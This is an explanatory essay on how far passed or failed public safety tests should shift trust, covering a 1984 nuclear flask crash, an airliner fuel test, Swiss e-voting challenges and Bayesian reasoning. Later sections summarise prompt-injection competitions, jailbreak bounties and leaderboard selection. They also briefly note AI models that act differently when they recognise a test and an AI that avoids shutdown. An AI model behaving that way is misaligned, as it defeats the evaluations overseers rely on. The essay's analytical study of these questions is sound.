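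### The train and the flask

The electricity board moved spent fuel from its power stations to a reprocessing plant, mostly by rail, in heavy steel containers called flasks. It had made more than 7,000 of these journeys since 1962 without an accident that released radioactivity. International regulations required each flask design to survive a 9-metre drop onto an unyielding target, a fall onto a steel bar, half an hour in an 800°C fire and immersion in water. Like most applicants, the board dropped scale models to show that its designs met the impact rules.

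A royal commission on pollution had been surprised to learn that the tests used only models. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* reports that other critics wanted to know whether a real flask would behave the same way, and that the board had resisted full-size tests because of the cost. In April 1984, an MP told a transport minister that a simulated crash in public would reassure people much more than any statement the minister could make (Hansard, 1984).

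By then the Central Electricity Generating Board had dropped a full-size flask in public, in March, and was preparing the train crash as part of a four-year, £4 million programme. In its brochure for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the board explained that MPs, trade unionists and councillors had worried that people did not understand its case. It described the crash as a dramatic demonstration of its "total confidence" in its flasks and "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise", although it would produce data. This description is close to Collins's definition of a display.

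The guests came from London by chartered train and watched from stands about 100 metres behind the point of impact. A 48-tonne flask lay on the track with steel bars inside in place of fuel. It was on a wagon without wheels, as if the wagon had derailed, and its lid faced the oncoming train. A 140-tonne locomotive pulling three empty carriages accelerated over about eight miles and hit the flask at 100 mph.

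The crash wrecked the locomotive, but the flask held. In *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, the engineers Tso, Vince and Young (2007) report that the pressure inside fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, a change the gauge could barely register. If the loss was real, it corresponds to about half a litre of water, which would not have affected anyone's health. More than 300 journalists and photographers were there, and the engineers say that hundreds of millions of people had seen the crash on television within a day.

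### Why the drop was harsher than the crash

The board called the flask's position on the track the worst imaginable, but it had calculated that the peak force of the crash would be only about half that of the 9-metre drop. The measured force was even lower.

| | Drop onto the anvil | Train crash |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | about 30 mph | 100 mph |
| Time over which the flask's speed changed | 0.0145 seconds | about 0.1 seconds (predicted) |
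| Peak force on the flask | 75 meganewtons | 29 meganewtons |

This is surprising, because the train carried more than fifty times as much energy as the falling flask. But a locomotive crumples, and a flask on a railway line can move. At first only the locomotive pushes on the flask and its wagon, which weighed 61 tonnes together, because the carriages behind are still crushing their own front ends. If the locomotive, flask and wagon then move off together, their speed follows from the conservation of momentum:

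140 × 100 mph ÷ (140 + 61) ≈ 70 mph

The average force is the mass multiplied by the change in speed, divided by the time it takes. For the crash, this gives 61 tonnes × 31 metres per second ÷ 0.1 seconds, or about 19 meganewtons. In the drop, 48 tonnes slowed from 13 metres per second to zero in 0.0145 seconds, which gives about 44 meganewtons. The anvil barely gave way, so the flask had to absorb the impact almost at once.

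Supporters and critics can both use this result. Tso and colleagues, one of whom worked for the engineering firm that had been the board's main contractor, take it as evidence that the regulations are strict, since the required drop was much harsher than a very severe collision. A critic can reply that the crash added little to the evidence, because any flask that had passed the drop would be expected to survive the train. The Railway Magazine reports that the board used the same flask it had dropped in March. The board had also rehearsed the crash with scale models, and none of the model flasks leaked.

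Dropping the steel box from the height of a house was a harsher test than hitting it with an express train. Most viewers would have thought the opposite, because the train crash looks much more frightening, so the weaker test was more persuasive.

### What the crash left out

Greenpeace was not persuaded. The catalogue entry for a radio interview, LBC/IRN's *Nuclear cargo train crash tests fixed* (1984), describes a spokesman explaining how the tests "were fixed". Collins reports more specific objections: the board had chosen a strong type of flask and a fairly soft-nosed locomotive, had taken the wheels off the wagon, and had not tested a collision with something that doesn't crumple, such as a bridge abutment.

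Documents from the board and its engineers confirm several of the facts behind these complaints, but not the charge of rigging. The flask was new, and its body was a single steel forging, so it needed no welds. The board said it had not chosen a used flask because the workshops preparing it were not licensed to handle radioactive material. But the single-forging design was still replacing older ones. In an undated exchange recorded in Hansard as *Nuclear waste transportation*, the transport secretary told MPs that model tests of an obsolete type suggested a weld could crack slightly in an extreme impact. He added that this did not directly apply to the types then being phased out, but that the board was withdrawing those faster and he was cancelling their certificates. Viewers who concluded that nuclear flasks in general were safe had seen only the best design tested.

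The board chose the locomotive for its power and availability. The board calculated that this heavier engine would exert the same peak force at 90 mph as a high-speed train at 125 mph, and that the wagon made little difference to that force. These are reasonable answers to two of Greenpeace's objections, but accepting them requires trust in the board's calculations, and the crash was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

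The objection about abutments is harder to dismiss. When the board's engineers surveyed the 1,535 kilometres of road and rail used by the flasks, they listed rock outcrops, tunnel mouths, bridge abutments and high bridges as significant hazards. They visited 77 of the 937 bridges on the routes and found 55 with structures higher than 9 metres, one of them 50 metres above the ground. A fall from such a bridge could be gentler than the regulatory drop if the flask landed in soil, or harsher if it landed on rock. The engineers argued that the worst falls were extremely unlikely. They estimated the chance of a second impact onto rock from more than 20 metres at about one in 100 million a year, and expected a collision like the staged one about once in 75,000 years.

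The crash also involved no fire. The board had dealt with the fire requirement by calculation, so the public saw only the part of the safety case that suited television and had to trust the board on the rest. *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), a review commissioned by Greenpeace UK, argues that these flasks are most vulnerable to a long fire in a tunnel. Such a fire occurred five months after the crash, when a petrol train burned for days in the Summit Tunnel in northern England, though it carried no nuclear fuel.

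Television viewers could easily feel that they had checked the flask for themselves. Historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described an early version of this effect in their study of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist. As Nye (2017) summarises it, Boyle staged experiments before witnesses, then published written accounts to reach people who had not been there. He described his apparatus in great detail and reported failed experiments, so that readers could judge how he had worked. Although viewers of the crash film could see the test itself, they learned much less than Boyle's readers about how it had been set up, including how the board had chosen the flask, the locomotive and the angle.

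The board took a risk, because a leak in front of seven television crews would have been a disaster for it. Viewers could fairly conclude that it believed its flask would hold. How much that should reassure them depends on whether the board had good grounds for its belief, which was the original dispute. Critics also questioned the price. Hansard (1984) records Lord Dunleath asking in October whether the £1.6 million spent on the demonstration was a sensible use of public money. The government replied that it was, because moving fuel safely was essential to a business that earned revenue. The sociologist Claude Rosental has pointed out that demonstrations often serve to win allies and support for a project as well as to prove something, and this one plainly did both.

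### The airliner that caught fire

The American crash shows what happens when a public demonstration doesn't produce the expected result. When an airliner crashes, fuel spraying from a torn wing forms a fine mist. A spark can turn the mist into a fireball, which may kill people who survived the impact. The Federal Aviation Administration spent years looking for an additive that would keep the fuel in larger drops. *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft* (Yaffee) is the programme's final report. Small-scale trials and ground tests had gone well, and the agency was considering a rule that would require airlines to use the new fuel.

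The agency and NASA then loaded the fuel into a Boeing 720 and, on 1 December 1984, flew it by remote control into the ground at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Air Facts' *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016), the claim was that the fuel might prevent a fire or hold it back long enough for people to escape. The agencies also put dummies with instruments in the cabin to learn how seats and fittings would behave. They had rehearsed for four years, and they called the event a "Controlled Impact Demonstration". The list of papers for a later Federal Aviation Administration conference calls the full-scale work a "validation phase". These terms suggest that the agencies expected to confirm what they already believed.

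The aircraft was supposed to slide on its belly, wings level, into steel cutters that would slit the fuel tanks. Instead it came down with its left wing low and swung sideways. A cutter went into an engine that was still running, and a fireball engulfed the plane. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the fire.

To a lay viewer, the fuel had obviously failed, and Air Facts calls the crash an ill-conceived experiment that "went up in smoke". Supporters of the fuel saw a freak accident. According to Collins, they argued that no additive could cope with fuel pouring into a broken, running engine, and that the first burst of flame had died down quickly enough to suggest that the additive had helped. Like Greenpeace after the flask test, they used the details of the test to argue that it did not represent a typical crash, but they thought it had been too harsh, whereas Greenpeace had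 thought the flask test too gentle.

Their argument may be correct, even though it sounds like an excuse from agencies that designed the crash themselves and would surely have accepted a success. Nobody crashed a second Boeing in the same way with ordinary fuel, so there was no control. The film would look much the same whether the additive had made the fire less severe or had no effect. The flask test was better in this respect, because engineers could compare the measured force and leakage with limits fixed beforehand.

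The agency dropped its plan to require the fuel. One crash was weak evidence of how the fuel would perform in crashes generally, but it refuted the strongest version of the claim, that the additive would prevent a fire in any crash that people might otherwise survive. Although the crash failed as a public demonstration, it worked quite well as an experiment, and the agency used other measurements from it in its work on cabin fire safety.

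### The voting system that nobody broke into

In both crashes, the organisation making the claim designed the test. In an open challenge, opponents choose how to attack, but the claimant still writes the rules. Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal company, held one in 2019 for its internet voting system. Four cantons were already using one version, and Swiss Post wanted approval for a newer one that would also produce mathematical proofs that the votes had been counted correctly. These proofs were meant to let auditors detect any manipulation, even by insiders.

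The public intrusion test ran from 25 February to 24 March. People who registered could attack the system during a mock vote, and Post offered up to 150,000 francs in rewards. A minor weakness would earn 100 francs, and changing votes without detection would earn up to 50,000. The rules excluded attacks on voters' own computers, on Post's staff and on its other services. Separately, as federal rules required, Post published the source code, which researchers could get under certain conditions.

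About 3,200 people from 137 countries registered. They sent in 173 reports, of which Post accepted 16, all in the least serious category. Nobody got into the electronic ballot box, and the system passed on the terms Post had set.

By the time the test ended, however, researchers had found that the new safeguard didn't work. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code outside the official programme and published *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* ("This is not a proof") on 12 March. They showed that someone who controlled a central part of the system could change votes and still produce a proof that the count was correct. Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines found the same flaw independently.

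Post replied that an attacker would first have to get past its other defences and would need help from insiders, and that its software supplier, Scytl, was correcting the error. This was true, but the safeguard was supposed to protect voters from those insiders. Later in March, the researchers reported more flaws, one of which affected the version that the four cantons were using. On 29 March, Post withdrew that version from the vote due in May, saying it had no sign of manipulation in earlier votes. It abandoned the version altogether in July.

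The intrusion test was unlikely to reveal these flaws, however long it ran, because participants had to get in from outside before they could exploit any of them. Anyone who heard only that 3,200 people had failed to break in would have trusted the system more just when there was good reason to trust it less. Although the open challenge made a better headline, the useful scrutiny came from a few specialists who read the code, which Post also had to publish.

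Post then bought the software from Scytl and developed it further. It began publishing the new code in 2021, with a permanent programme that pays up to 250,000 francs for reported flaws. In 2022 it held another intrusion test, which lasted four weeks and had some 3,400 participants, and again nobody reached the ballot box. Three cantons resumed internet voting in June 2023. The second pass is stronger evidence of security than the first, mainly because outside experts had been able to examine the design for much longer. How much any such result should change an observer's mind depends on the test's chance of finding a serious flaw (calculated in the next section).

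### Whether trust changed

Marshall said viewers ought to be convinced, and the MP had predicted they would be reassured. Collins feared they would be convinced too easily. There seems to be no published survey of the same people's views on nuclear flasks before and after the crash, so none of these expectations has been properly tested. The size of the television audience doesn't show whether viewers were convinced. Anti-nuclear campaigners went on opposing the trains, but they were not the people most likely to be persuaded, so their continued opposition is little guide to how everyone else reacted.

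The evidence from the airliner and the Swiss test also doesn't measure what the public thought. The American agency's decision to abandon the fuel shows that officials changed their plans, and Post's withdrawal shows that the flaws had consequences. Swiss opponents of internet voting began collecting signatures for a ban in the same month as the revelations, but they had prepared their campaign before anyone published the flaws, so the timing is weak evidence that the revelations reduced trust.

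Better evidence comes from survey experiments on elections, where officials also have to persuade people that a system works. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe and colleagues described post-election audits to about 2,000 Americans and randomly varied the details, such as who carried out the audit, how officials announced the result and how large an error the auditors found. How the audit was conducted affected people's confidence more than what it found.

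An audit can help people place their trust well only if bad findings reduce their confidence, and these respondents gave the findings less weight than the procedure. It is still reasonable to care who does the checking, since an audit by a partisan group may deserve little trust whatever it reports. The respondents were also judging brief descriptions of imaginary audits, and people who watched their own candidate lose a real recount might react very differently.

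In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey, Nyhan and colleagues report that giving people in the United States and Brazil factual information about the measures that protect elections from fraud increased their confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. Official explanations can therefore raise trust without a public test. The experiments don't show whether watching officials test a voting machine would work better than reading about it. The researchers also did not compare sound elections with flawed ones, so they can't tell whether the same text would have reassured people about a system like Swiss Post's in 2019.

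Researchers could test Collins's worry directly with the film of the flask crash. They could ask a group to rate the safety of nuclear transport, show the film to a random half, and tell some of those viewers that the 9-metre drop had struck the flask more than twice as hard as the crash did. If viewers who weren't told about the drop also rated protection against long fires more highly, they would be giving the board credit for something the crash didn't test.

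## How much should a passed or failed public test change a careful observer's mind?

Passing a public test can be very weak evidence of safety, as Swiss Post's first intrusion test showed. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the test's detection probability, the chance that the test reveals a serious flaw if one exists.

Suppose 200 companies each sell one battery design, 100 of the designs have a serious flaw, and sound designs always pass testing. A strong test catches 90 of the flawed designs, so 110 designs pass and 10 of them (9%) are flawed. A weak test catches only 20, so 180 designs pass and 80 of them (44%) are flawed. An observer who thought a company's design had a 50% chance of being flawed should lower that to 9% if it passes the strong test, but should hardly change her mind if it passes the weak one.

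This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the detection probability, then:

chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After passing a weak test (d = 0.2) | After passing a strong test (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
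| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% |

Two reasonable people can see the same test passed and still disagree widely about safety. Someone who was almost sure that a battery was dangerous should still think it about as likely to be dangerous as safe after it passes a strong test. Marshall was too quick to say that nothing would convince people who still had doubts after the train crash. They may have started with stronger doubts than he did, or thought the test was easier to pass than he did.

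Observers seldom know d, the chance that a test catches a fault that is present. An organiser could estimate it by secretly including some products with known faults and counting how many the tester catches. If a fire investigator spots nine out of ten sabotaged batteries, his finding nothing wrong with the company's own batteries means more. But the estimate covers only faults like the planted ones. For example, a test that drives a nail into each battery may catch nearly all those that burn when punctured but miss all those that overheat while charging.

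### Why 100 testers count for fewer

An open challenge is meant to make up for each tester's limited skill by using many testers. If 100 people work independently and each has a 1% chance of finding an existing flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance that at least one finds it is then 63%, and a pass lowers an observer's estimate that there is a flaw from 50% to 27%.

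Real testers are not independent, because they learn from the same sources, use the same tools and have trouble with the same problems. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern among programmers. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. The researchers then ran a million tests on each version. Six versions never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But versions failed the same test much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, and on some tests eight versions failed. The students were writing programs rather than looking for flaws in them, but testers who find the same things difficult will probably miss the same flaws.

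Suppose the 100 testers fall into ten groups, and everyone in a group tries the same thing. Together they provide only as much evidence as ten independent testers. The chance of detecting a flaw, if one exists, drops from 63% to about 10%, and a pass leaves a 47% chance that there is a flaw.

Participants in public tests also differ in skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate AI models by hiding instructions in material such as emails and web pages. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the number of participants is a poor measure of how thorough such a test was.

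### Publishing one pass out of three

A company can also weaken a strong test by repeating it in private. Suppose it can run the test three times and publish only one pass. If a flawed battery has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of passing at least once. An observer who knows this should put the chance of a flaw at 21% after the published pass, instead of the 9% that would be right if the company had run the test only once. With ten private attempts, it would be 39%. If the company had to publish all three results and all three were passes, the chance would be only 0.1%.

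These figures assume that a flawed battery passes or fails each run independently, perhaps because the nail sometimes misses the weak spot. If a battery that fails once always fails, repeating the test does not help the company, and the figure stays at 9%.

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few developers test several versions privately and withhold scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The scores measured popularity rather than safety, but the same method would work on a safety test. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish every score. Several disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

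Outsiders don't know how many versions of a model a company tested privately, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, because similar versions tend to get similar scores. But on another leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically convincing even assuming no hidden attempts.

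### A thousand trials without a failure

For claims about how often something fails, statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If n similar, independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3% per trial, because a product that really failed 0.3% of the time would get through 1,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. After 60 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 5%.

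Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a best guess, to be cautious, can backfire. For example, a shop might keep an old battery that fails 0.2% of the time because it assumes the new one, which had no failures in 1,000 trials, fails 0.3% of the time. The three recommend combining the trials with whatever else is known about the product, which matters most when there are no failures to count. Even an observer who assumes no prior knowledge has to choose how to represent that ignorance, and two standard ways of doing so give best estimates of about 0.1% and 0.05% from the same 1,000 trials.

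Ordinary testing can't verify very demanding claims. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) discuss aircraft equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Faster computers can now simulate many tests, but people then have to trust the simulation and the program that checks the answers.

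In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a harm is rare enough, no practical number of independent trials can make a clean result informative. Suppose a flaw causes harm once in 100,000 uses. A thousand trials have about a 1% chance of revealing it, so an observer who thought the flaw was 50% likely before the test should still think it just under 50% likely after a pass.

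The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble what will happen later, as do more sophisticated methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing that limits the risk of stopping while unseen failures are still too common. But its guarantee holds for a given distribution of inputs, and an attacker will look for inputs the testers didn't try.

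An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3% of 1.8 million attempts made an AI model break a rule. Yet when the researchers reused attacks from the contest, they needed only ten queries to trigger nearly all the forbidden behaviours in most models.

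*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that an attacker who waits until after an assessment to act leaves exactly the same assessment record as no attacker. In the paper's model, changing the test alone can't reduce the worst-case risk. An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem.

### What one failure shows

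A single fire refutes the claim that a battery never catches fire, but it is weak evidence of how often such batteries burn. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, all 13 models failed at least once, so none of them is immune to hidden instructions. But someone who heard only that every model had failed would not know that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least, a seventeenfold difference.

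Even those percentages don't estimate everyday risk, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't. Participants also chose which models and tasks to spend their time on.

Before deciding what a failure means, an observer should check that it happened. So far, the calculations have assumed that a sound product always passes, but tests raise false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated scorer that reported many successful attacks on an AI system. Most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. *Agentic Security* estimates that common scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 1,000 attempts produce 90 correct flags and 270 false ones, so three-quarters of the reported failures are false alarms.

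False alarms weaken the evidence from a failed test much more than the evidence from a passed one. Suppose both battery tests wrongly fail one sound battery in ten. This raises the chance of a flaw after a pass on the strong test only from 9% to 10%. It lowers the chance of a flaw after a failure from 100% to 90% on the strong test and to 67% on the weak one. A second tester who can reproduce the fire would remove much of this doubt.

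### Schneier's case against prize contests

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that an unclaimed prize is no evidence that a product is secure. His three reasons all amount to saying that such a contest is unlikely to reveal a flaw.

The rules of public code-breaking contests are usually unfair to the attackers. Serious analysts assume that an attacker knows how the encryption method works and may have some of the original text, but many contests withhold both. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the cipher FEAL published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

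Second, nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may all try the same things, or may not be competent.

Third, the prize is rarely worth the work. Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for a competent analyst, and at that rate $10,000 pays for 80 hours. An analyst might need much longer, and would probably earn nothing. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply, adds that someone who finds a flaw may keep quiet and exploit it once the product is on sale.

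Schneier compares such a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who can steal a book from his house. If nobody does, he says, the contest has proved nothing. That is slightly too strong, because a pass is some evidence against a flaw if the contest had any chance of finding one. But if that chance is 5%, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 49%, so he is right for practical purposes.

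Schneier allows exceptions. He praises contests to factor large numbers because researchers already wanted to solve that problem. He also defends the contest his team ran for Twofish, its own encryption method. The contest offered $10,000 for the best criticism, with the whole method public and no fixed definition of a win. Schneier was not a neutral judge of that contest, but its rules let people report a partial weakness, which would not have counted in the FEAL contest.

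### What open challenges can find

Defenders of open challenges reply that such challenges attract talented people the organisation would never have thought of hiring, and that these people find flaws private tests miss. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) supports this with data on bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reported software flaws. A person's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls sharply with each one they find, so it helps to bring in people with different skills and habits. But their attention is limited, and new bounty programmes draw reports away from existing ones.

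Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical and other weapons. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the filter on every forbidden question, and offered up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week. That version held for five days, but by the end of the week one of the 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak. The company published the result and paid $55,000 to the four participants who had got through all the questions.

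The invited and open tests can't be compared cleanly, because the filter had changed, the public test had eight questions instead of ten, and an automatic grader gave public participants quick feedback. Still, the result fits the defenders' view that a wider crowd can find what a smaller one missed. It also fits Schneier's view, because anyone who had taken the first 3,000 hours as proof of security would soon have had to reconsider. Anthropic has since reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer filter, which have found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak so far. That is encouraging, but the original prototype had withstood attacks for longer.

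A challenge can therefore be useful for finding flaws even if it is weak evidence that none remain. A company that runs one to improve its product should welcome a win, because it reveals a flaw the company can try to fix.

### When agreeing to a test is informative

An observer can sometimes learn from a company's willingness to be tested, even before the result. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who was bluffing. Suppose a public pass is worth £10 million to a battery company and a public failure costs it £20 million. A company that knows its battery is sound expects to gain £10 million from any fair test. A company that knows its battery is flawed expects:

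- strong test: 0.1 × £10 million − 0.9 × £20 million = −£17 million
- weak test: 0.8 × £10 million − 0.2 × £20 million = +£4 million

A company with a flawed battery has reason to refuse the strong test and accept the weak one. Agreeing to the strong test is therefore good evidence that the battery is sound, while agreeing to the weak one shows only that the company wants publicity. Neither is evidence of soundness if the company can hide a failure, because it then has nothing to lose. A standing offer such as Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* keeps a company at risk for longer than a one-week contest, provided the public hears about serious findings.

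In practice, companies don't always know whether their product is sound, as the American airliner crash showed, so some with flawed batteries will accept even a strong test. Suppose that 90% of companies with sound batteries agree to the test, and so do 30% of companies with flawed ones. If an observer starts out thinking that a flaw is 50% likely, the company's agreement should lower that estimate to 25%, and a pass should then lower it to 3%. A refusal should raise it from 50% to 88%. But a company may also refuse because the test is expensive, would expose trade secrets or is run by a hostile critic. If half of the companies with sound batteries refused for such reasons, a refusal should raise the estimate only to 58%.

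## Have public contests and exposed failures changed trust in AI developers?

Organisers of some public contests about AI asked audiences the same question before and afterwards, and the answers shifted by a few percentage points on average. But they asked how dangerous AI is, which doesn't measure trust in the companies that build it. Someone can fear that AI will wipe out humanity and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

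### Votes in the hall and votes at home

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat to humanity. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila as arguing that it does. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against them.

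Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and about nine in ten said they might change their minds. Munk Debates reports a net shift of 3% against the motion, which leaves about 64% in favour, while the technology blog Global Nerdy reports a shift of 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the vote moved towards them, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The hall seats about 2,600 people, so a shift of three points would be roughly 80 people if every seat was filled and everyone voted.

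Munk Debates describes the 3% as the share of the audience who changed their opinions, but it is the difference between the opening and closing totals, so more people may have switched sides. The opening totals add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to pick a side. Some of the change may have come from people who had guessed in the first vote.

Because LeCun worked for Meta, the debate was close to an AI developer defending itself in front of a voting audience. But the audience voted only on whether AI research threatens humanity's survival, so the result doesn't show whether anyone came to think better of Meta.

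Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* (2026), held in San Francisco on 22 October, came closer to the question of trust. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, said people should stop trusting AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel on a user's behalf. She argued that an agent needs deep access to a user's accounts and that outsiders can hijack it. She cited a test in which attempts to hijack Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 11% of the time, even with its protections on. She also told the audience to look at Signal's published code rather than trust what she said about the app.

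Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replied that agents can do the tedious work of protecting privacy. He said he had used Meta's agent, Muse, that day to block five large data brokers with a six-word instruction.

Open to Debate appears to have held only one vote on the motion, after the episode came out on 6 November, so the result can't show that the debate changed anyone's mind. The recording goes straight from the introductions to the opening statements, without a vote in the room, and Open to Debate mentioned no earlier vote when it invited listeners to take part. On 15 November, it announced the result as a graphic and noted that the percentages covered everyone who had voted on Substack, YouTube, social media and its own website. For its next two debates, it asked subscribers to predict how the debate would go before the premiere, but those predictions don't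 measure the subscribers' own views.

One listener commented that they used Signal and were entirely on Whittaker's side, but thought Chilson had made a good point. If this person voted, their vote would look the same in the count as one from someone Whittaker had persuaded.

The same organisation, then called Intelligence Squared U.S., did take an opening vote at a 2016 debate on whether to distrust the promises of AI. VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* gives the starting figures as 30% for distrust, 41% against and 29% undecided. VICE's reporter arrived ready to defend AI but had changed sides by the end. With so many people undecided, the speakers had much more room to win people over than the Toronto speakers did.

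### An hour at Harvard

Matching each person's answers from before and after an event shows much more than comparing the totals. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched answers this way for a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

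About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most of that apparent 20-point rise comes from the width of the ranges, because a few people near the middle can move the median into the next range even when most of the audience doesn't change its answer.

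| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed most, which fits the finding from Sierra Leone that debates have more effect when people have heard little about the speakers. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour on a subject most of them barely knew beforehand.

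However, the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. Respondents may well have judged how much they had known beforehand by how much of what they heard was new to them. This would produce some of the pattern in the table even if familiarity made no difference.

There was no control group either, and one of the two researchers, Soares, had given the talk they were evaluating. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a case for alarm may feel some pressure to report more alarm, even anonymously. The audience was also unusually concerned before the talk. Its median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although the researchers' question did not include the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. And 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with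 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

The Harvard event was closer to a demanding interview than a debate, because Kestin wasn't arguing for a position of his own. Alarm rose there, where the only advocate was alarmed, but fell slightly in Toronto, where two sceptics had half the time. Two events can't establish a rule, but these don't suggest that audiences were moving towards the same view regardless of who spoke.

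### Weeks of argument between forecasters

An evening of debate may be too short to change people's minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptionally good record in forecasting tournaments. They had no audience to impress. The institute published the results in 2024.

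The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, nearly all because the concerned group lowered its estimate. That group still thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. The researchers concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

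The researchers doubt that the participants had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried. They also asked both groups to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the participants correctly predicted how they would react, learning the answer would close about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups, on average.

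This measurement is useful because people rarely say in advance how much a test would change their minds. It suggests that most of the disagreement would remain even after a dramatic demonstration by 2030. But people may be wrong about how they would react, and a frightening event could affect them more than the idea of one did.

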